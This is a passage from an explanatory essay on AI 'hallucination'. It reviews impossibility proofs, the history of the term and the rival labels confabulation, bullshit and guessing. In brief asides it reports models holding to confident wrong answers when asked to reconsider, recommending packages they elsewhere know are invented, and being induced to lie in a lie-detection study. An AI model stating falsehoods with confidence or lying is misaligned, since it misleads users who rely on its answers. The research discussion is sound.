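However, the arithmetic example partly undermines the argument. The answer to 1 × 2 follows logically from the two statements, and a calculator handles sums that nobody has entered before without risking false generalization. Hume's and Russell's doubts about induction apply when the future can differ from the past, as it can with elections or an unexplored planet, but not when fixed rules determine the answer. Even where the doubts apply, errors can be rare despite the lack of a guarantee, as with the turkey,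 whose prediction was right every day but one.

Popular myths also don't clearly fit the classification. A model that repeats a common falsehood has memorized its training text correctly and may not have generalized at all. An error that is "correctable in principle" can still be hard to correct in practice. In the editing experiments, a changed fact often failed to carry over to rewordings and related questions.

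Karpowicz cites a 2025 result showing that a program can't learn to detect hallucinations in general if it sees only correct examples, but can if experts also give it labeled errors. Karpowicz also distinguishes between whether an answer is true and whether the evidence supports it. A program can sometimes check whether an answer follows from an agreed body of evidence, much as a proof checker does, but the answer can still be false if the evidence is false.

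Bowen Xu concludes that people should tolerate some hallucinations as a by-product of how these systems learn, just as they live with their own perceptual illusions. Xu also recommends designing models whose mistakes people can understand. But whether to tolerate even an unavoidable error depends on the harm it could do. An unfounded guess about a film may be harmless, while the dose of a blood-clot drug needs an independent check. Xu accepts that developers can make errors rare or negligible in restricted domains and should keep reducing them there.

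### What the proofs rule out

In the most demanding sense, eliminating errors means building a model that makes none on any input and still gives useful answers. The proofs show that no program can correctly answer every question of certain kinds, such as whether programs halt. They also show that no training procedure can guarantee an error-free model whatever the truth turns out to be. Neither result excludes a model that answers many questions correctly and declines the rest.

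Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli grant that a model that never answers never hallucinates, but maintain that a model will hallucinate "in some formal world" if it answers any question outside its training data. This is true but not very informative, because even a model that correctly adds two large numbers with a calculator would be wrong in a world where addition worked differently. Their basic definition also allows only one correct output per question, so it counts "I don't know" as an error unless that is the correct output. Suzuki's definition can accept both the answer and "I don't know".

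The proof by Suzuki and colleagues uses a program that memorizes acceptable answers and gives an empty reply when it has none stored. They count an empty reply as an error unless an empty text is acceptable. If an empty reply counts as abstaining instead, the program never says anything false, however little data it has, and more data only lets it answer more questions. The theorems therefore leave room for a system that abstains, and the practical difficulty is answering new questions reliably.

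The theorems do not rule out a model that answers every question in a bounded domain correctly, because a table of answers can cover any finite set of questions. Bowen Xu points out that the texts a real model reads and writes have a maximum length, so even the set of all its possible inputs is finite. This helps very little in practice, because a model that accepts a million tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 has $10^{5{,}000{,}000}$ possible inputs of that length alone, far too many to store. Rules such as those of arithmetic can cover domains too large for a table.

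The theorems also don't rule out removing any particular known error. A developer could attach a list of corrections to a model and fix every mistake on the list. But in the diagonal argument, the corrected model is another program with its own row, and for some choice of ground truth it answers some other question wrongly.

None of the proofs predicts which errors a model will repeat. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli assume that a model gives one fixed output for each input, as do Suzuki and colleagues. Every error in their theorems therefore recurs by definition, so the theorems don't distinguish DeepSeek-V3's three different wrong birthdays from a wrong answer that is the same every time. The diagonal argument does specify a question that each state gets wrong, but only in a world constructed for that purpose.

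The impossibility proofs also don't show how often errors occur in practice. A model that errs on infinitely many inputs, or with nonzero probability, could have an error rate of one in a billion or one in two. The bound based on facts seen only once in training does give a rate, but mainly for guesses about facts the model has never learned, and those guesses tend to vary from one attempt to the next.

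## What "hallucination" means and which word fits these errors

In the 2024 proof that hallucination is inevitable, "I don't know" is a hallucination unless it is the one correct output, whereas Kim and colleagues never count it as a hallucination. Anyone comparing results across papers therefore has to check how each paper defines the word. Some researchers would rather replace the word, but they disagree about what to use instead.

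### From enlarged faces to false statements

In psychiatry, a hallucination is a perception without an external stimulus, such as hearing a voice when nobody has spoken. The word's use in AI seems to come from "Hallucinating Faces", a 2000 paper by Simon Baker and Takeo Kanade (von Csefalvay, 2025, *Just noise in the neurons*). Their program enlarged small images of faces by filling in detail it had learned from other faces, whereas older programs calculated each new pixel from its neighbors with a fixed formula. The invented detail was intentional, so the word didn't yet refer to an error.

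*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) traces how the meaning changed from there. In 2019, researchers used the word for translations unrelated to the original sentence, which a small change to the input could trigger. By 2020, summarization researchers used it for any passage the source document didn't support, even if the passage was true. They later distinguished "intrinsic" hallucinations, which contradict the source, from "extrinsic" ones, which the source neither supports nor contradicts.

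Chatbots often answer without a source document, so researchers began checking their answers against facts about the world, and "hallucination" came to mean almost any fluent falsehood. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 uses the word for content that is "nonsensical or untruthful in relation to certain sources". As Pantsar and Fabry (2024) point out in *How Not to Talk about Chatbot Mistakes*, OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that the term may give people a wrong idea of how the model learns, but still uses it throughout the report.

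These meanings can conflict. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a model reads "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London" and is then asked where Holmes lives.

| Answer | If the passage is the standard | If the real world is the standard |
|---|---|---|
| He lives at 221B Baker Street. | Correct | False |
| He is a fictional character and has no real address. | Hallucination | Correct |

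A model that gives the second answer every time makes a systematic error by one standard and no error by the other. A claim that a method "reduces hallucinations by 40%" means little unless it specifies which standard was used.

### What researchers mean by it

Kim and colleagues audited 91 papers about text that had "hallucination" in the title and appeared at five leading conferences between 2021 and 2025.

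| Definition | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Any factual error, whether confident or not | 36 | 40% |
| Confident error | 32 | 35% |
| Output unfaithful to a source | 19 | 21% |
| Output that contradicts itself | 4 | 4% |

They also surveyed 24 first authors of such papers. Twenty-three said researchers should distinguish hallucination from uncertainty, but only four said their own work had done so. The sample is small, and it's easy to agree with a distinction in a survey, but the audit had a similar result. Most papers treated all wrong answers alike or used uncertainty as a stand-in for error.

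Even the narrower definition is ambiguous, because "confident" can describe either the answer's wording or the probability the model assigns to it. Kim and colleagues call an answer confident if it doesn't explicitly express uncertainty. By that standard, all three birthdays that DeepSeek-V3 invented were confident errors, although the changing dates suggest that the model had no strong preference for any of them. A wrong answer to which a model assigns a probability of 99% is also a confident error, but it needs a different explanation.

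Earlier surveys found the same inconsistency. Müller, Steiger and colleagues (2026), in *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)*, cite a 2024 search of 14 bibliographic databases that found no consistent use of "hallucination". They also cite an audit of 103 language-processing papers and an accompanying survey of 171 practitioners, in which about 40% of the researchers preferred the word "fabrication".

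### False memory instead of false perception

Some people with brain damage describe events that never happened, without meaning to deceive anyone. Clinicians call this confabulation. In *Borrowing Carefully*, a letter in the medical journal NEJM AI, Vannacci (2026) argues that confabulation is a better comparison for these errors than hallucination, because "hallucination" wrongly places the fault in perception. The technology journalist Benj Edwards made a similar case in 2023. He described confabulation as the brain filling a gap in memory with something convincing, and compared this to ChatGPT filling a gap in its information with plausible words.

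Some descriptions of confabulation include people who hold to their story when others argue against it. Language models similarly tended to keep the wrong answers they were most confident in when researchers asked them to reconsider, which further supports the comparison.

Pantsar and Fabry reply that specialists define confabulation in several incompatible ways. In the sense closest to Edwards's, a person who confabulates seems to remember an event from their own past, but a chatbot has no personal past to misremember. People also confabulate partly to make sense of their lives, which chatbots don't do as far as anyone knows. These differences are real, but Edwards said explicitly that ChatGPT doesn't work like a human brain, and his comparison requires only that both fill gaps with something plausible.

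A bigger problem with "confabulation" is that it implies a gap in knowledge, and many repeated errors don't involve one. A model that repeats a popular myth learned it from the training text. Mistral 7B named J.K. Rowling as the publisher of a Harry Potter book, though it had given the right publisher under another prompt. The word fits best when a model has never learned a fact, and then the wrong answers often vary.

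Researchers have also given "confabulation" two technical meanings. Farquhar's group uses it for arbitrary wrong answers that change from one sample to the next. Kim and colleagues use it for errors that no tested rewording corrects. If a model wrongly names Edwin Marsh as a library's architect under every wording and on every run, only Kim's group would call that a confabulation. A hospital buying a "confabulation detector" would need to know which meaning the seller uses, because semantic entropy, the detection method developed by Farquhar's group, misses errors like this one.

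Kim's group keeps "hallucination" as the general term precisely because it thinks "confabulation" covers only some of these errors.

### Indifference to truth

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished bullshitting from lying. Liars pay attention to the truth because they want to hide it, whereas bullshitters don't care whether what they say is true. Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater applied this idea to ChatGPT in a 2024 journal article, and then for general readers in the Scientific American article *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*.

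"ChatGPT is bullshit" contrasts ChatGPT with Macbeth, whose eyesight usually shows him what is in front of him but fails when he sees a dagger that isn't there. The paper argues that ChatGPT is designed only to produce text that sounds human, not to represent the world, so it is bullshitting even when the text is true. Unlike the word "hallucination", this account reflects the fact that a model produces its right and wrong answers by the same process, so a false answer doesn't require a malfunction.

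Their journal article separates "hard" bullshit, which is intended to mislead people about the speaker's aims, from "soft" bullshit, which is produced without that intention. They conclude that ChatGPT produces at least the soft kind. They add that it could count as a hard bullshitter if we describe it as having intentions, because its design makes readers think that a being with beliefs wrote the text. Pantsar and Fabry object that being able to describe a program as having intentions doesn't show that it has any. They also say there is no evidence that OpenAI set out to deceive users in this way, and that even soft bullshit presupposes a speaker with an agenda.

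The evidence from inside models is harder to reconcile with this position. Hicks, Humphries and Slater wrote that there is little reason to think ChatGPT's outputs are connected to any internal representation. But probes on hidden states can partly distinguish repeated errors from correct answers, so models evidently contain some information about whether their answers are true.

A defender could answer that having this information is different from caring about it, since a human bullshitter may also know the facts. The test is then whether the information affects what the model writes. Sometimes it does. When Wei and colleagues rewarded models for preferring "I don't know" to a false answer, the models gave far fewer false answers. At other times it seems not to, as when a model recommends a software package that, in a separate conversation, it identifies as invented. "Indifference" fairly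 describes that case, but not models in general.

If everything a model writes is bullshit, including the true statements, we can't use the word to distinguish errors from correct statements. The term also doesn't explain why some errors recur and others don't.

### Students who never leave a blank

In the Astral Codex Ten post *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations*, Scott Alexander compares models to students who don't know an exam answer. A student could write "John Smith" whenever a history question asks for a name. That guess would occasionally be right, unlike a blank, but most students are too embarrassed to try it. Models feel no embarrassment, and training has rewarded them for guessing. Kalai and colleagues open their paper with the same comparison.

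"Guess" has the best experimental support of the proposed names. It identifies a cause, and the experiments with penalties for wrong answers showed that changing that cause changes the behavior. It also makes the errors less mysterious. Alexander's main complaint about "hallucination" is that it makes models sound mad, which leads people to conclude that they can't be doing anything like thinking.

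One part of his account needs correcting, however. He writes that training doesn't punish wrong guesses. This is true of tests that give no points for either a wrong answer or a blank, but not of pretraining. There, the penalty is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose "my friend Mr." is followed by "Smith" 1% of the time. If the model gives "Smith" a probability of $q$, its average penalty for predicting whether "Smith" comes next is

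$$-0.01 \ln q - 0.99 \ln(1-q)$$

This is 0.056 when $q$ is 1% and 0.693 when $q$ is 50%, and it is lowest when $q$ equals the true frequency. Pretraining therefore favors accurate probabilities over exaggerated ones. The guess comes later, when the program has to pick a single token.

Alexander originally wanted to call these errors lies. His evidence is that features related to deception become active inside a model while it hallucinates, so it fails a kind of lie-detector test. He dropped the word because a model that writes "John Smith" has no better answer to hide.

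Lie detectors for models are also not yet reliable enough to show whether these errors are lies. Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog describes an experiment in which researchers got open models to lie in 12 settings and then trained the same models to recognize their lies. The AUROC was 0.95 for the types of lie used in training but about 0.70 to 0.75 for other types. A detector trained on deliberate lies could easily misjudge a wrong birthday. If it does flag the error as a lie, it may be responding to uncertainty or falsehood rather than to an intention to deceive.

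"Guess" suits the invented birthdays very well. A repeated answer can still be a guess, since a student can choose option C for every question they can't answer, and a model at temperature 0 will repeat even a date to which it assigns a very low probability. But people who guess are unsure, and Mistral 7B gave "J.K. Rowling" a probability of 99%. Calling such a model unsure because its hidden states often contain a trace of the error would stretch the word a long way, since the trace is only partly reliable and doesn't stop the model from giving the answer.

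### No metaphor at all

Pantsar and Fabry think it is a mistake to look for a better metaphor. A metaphor explains something unfamiliar by mapping it onto something familiar. For example, a tired person who says "I'm a little rusty today" is comparing their mind to a machine. Pantsar and Fabry describe three ways this can fail: the two things may be too different, there may be no workable mapping between them, or the supposedly familiar thing may be unclear.

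Pantsar and Fabry argue that "hallucination" fails in three ways. Hallucinations are conscious experiences, and there is no evidence that chatbots have any. Hallucinations also occur in perception, while chatbots make errors in producing language. And researchers who study human hallucinations don't agree on what they are. Pantsar and Fabry recommend plain descriptions such as "factually incorrect", "inaccurate" or "wrong". The abstract of their 2026 version in the journal Synthese names only hallucinating and bullshitting as popular metaphors, not confabulating.

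They anticipate the objection that this is only a matter of words. They respond that some people may take the metaphors literally and start treating a chatbot as someone with perceptions and intentions, for example when asking it for emotional support.

Their objection about perception is weaker for models that take images as input. The two models in Watanabe's tests described movement in pictures that should look still, which is at least similar to a hallucination, even if they probably just recognized the pattern. The requirement that specialists agree on a definition is also very strict, since it would count against "learning" and "memory", which AI researchers borrowed from psychology and use without much confusion.

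Bender and Inie (2026) go further in *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, objecting even to saying that these systems make "mistakes" or answer questions. By that standard, the title of Pantsar and Fabry's paper also makes these systems sound too human. But people can say that a calculator gave a wrong answer when it displays 5 for 2 + 2 without thinking that it has a mind.

Plain words don't guarantee a correct explanation either. Von Csefalvay argues that a model is "just wrong", but then calls hallucinations "the price we pay for the stochasticity of a model", meaning the randomness in how it picks tokens. That randomness can explain why a model gives a different birthday on each attempt, but not why it repeats the same error regardless of which tokens are sampled.

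The word "wrong" doesn't indicate whether an error will recur, but it is easy to qualify. For example, "wrong in all sixteen samples" describes what a tester observed without suggesting a cause.

### Keeping the word and stating the standard

Liu and colleagues consider it unrealistic to ban a word that everyone already uses. They want each test to specify what it takes to be true. In their framework, a tester has to state:

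- the reference world $W$, such as a document, a database or the current state of a web page;
- the view, meaning the part of that world that the model can see;
- the conflict policy $P$, which determines which source wins when two disagree.

The tester then splits an answer $y$ to an input $x$ into separate claims, $C(y)$, and labels each claim $c$ true, false or unknown. The answer contains a hallucination if at least one claim is false:

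$$\text{there is some } c \in C(y) \text{ with } T_{W,P}(x,c) = \text{false}$$

where $T_{W,P}$ is the rule that assigns the labels. In the Sherlock Holmes example, changing $W$ from the passage to the real world changes which answer is a hallucination. Likewise, the Western dose of t-PA is an error only by Japanese guidelines, so a medical test has to name its guidelines before anyone can interpret its error rate.

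The framework also separates false claims from bad decisions. If a payment page has a button labeled "Confirm Payment" and an AI agent tries to click a "Submit" button that doesn't exist, the agent is hallucinating. If it describes the page correctly but clicks "Cancel", it has made a planning error.

Liu and colleagues argue that correcting a model's overconfidence wouldn't remove the need for such a framework, because admitting doubt doesn't complete the task. For example, an agent whose picture of a page lacks a button may correctly say that it's unsure how to continue, but the payment still doesn't go through.

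The framework is inconsistent, though. Liu and colleagues want to reserve "hallucination" for errors that come from a wrong internal picture of the world, excluding cases in which a model is uncertain but has learned in training to sound sure. Their formula can't exclude those cases because it depends only on what the model wrote. If DeepSeek-V3 states a wrong birthday as fact, the answer counts as a hallucination whatever caused the error. Read literally, the formula is still useful for deciding whether an answer is wrong, but it doesn't show why the error happened or whether the model will repeat it.

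This definition also doesn't fully cover the older ones, which counted a true sentence in a summary as a hallucination if the source document didn't support it. Under the new one, that sentence would be "unknown", unless the tester adds a rule that anything missing from the document is false.

### What the choice changes

The definition of "hallucination" can change a reported error rate even if the answers stay the same. When Kim and colleagues allowed models to say "I don't know", the share of errors that met their definition of hallucination fell from 98% to 68%. If they had counted every failure to answer correctly as a hallucination, the share would have been 100% both times and would not have shown the improvement.

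A test can have "hallucination" in its name without checking whether anything is false. Müller and colleagues had 193 people talk to chatbots and then rate them on ten statements. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average score was 0.34 for factual accuracy, 0.18 for verifiable sources and 0.09 for presentation that isn't deceptive. Müller and colleagues state that these scores measure how reliable the chatbots seemed, and that nobody checked the answers. A confident error that a user doesn't notice wouldn't lower a chatbot's score, so this scale is a poor way to look for systematic errors.

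The word "hallucination" may also affect whom people blame. In 2023, a lawyer got into trouble over a legal brief that cited fictitious cases from ChatGPT. Hicks, Humphries and Slater worry that treating the program as an agent shifts blame away from its users and programmers. Von Csefalvay adds that the law excuses some people whose illness kept them from understanding what they were doing, and that medical words could suggest a similar excuse for software. Pantsar and Fabry suspect that companies like the word because it disguises a weakness in their products.

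These concerns are plausible, but none of these writers cites an experiment in which changing the word changed whom people blamed. "Bullshitter" also makes the program sound like an agent, so it's a strange choice for anyone who wants to avoid that. Changing the word would also leave part of the problem unsolved. When people assert something, they take on a commitment to their listeners. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* argues that a chatbot's statements leave a gap in responsibility, because existing accounts that treat the chatbot as speaking for someone else don't settle who has that commitment.

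United Nations University's *The Concern Around Saying AI ‘Hallucinates’* also claims that the word slows progress toward more reliable systems. That is hard to reconcile with the large drops in error rates that OpenAI has reported for what it calls hallucinations. The word could still misdirect effort, because each name suggests a different remedy. "Hallucination" sounds like a passing symptom in an otherwise healthy system, and "bullshit" sounds like a flaw that no adjustment would cure. "Confabulation" suggests supplying the missing fact, which does correct some errors. "Guess" suggests penalizing wrong answers, which works well when a model's confidence is low but would do little about a myth it holds with high confidence.
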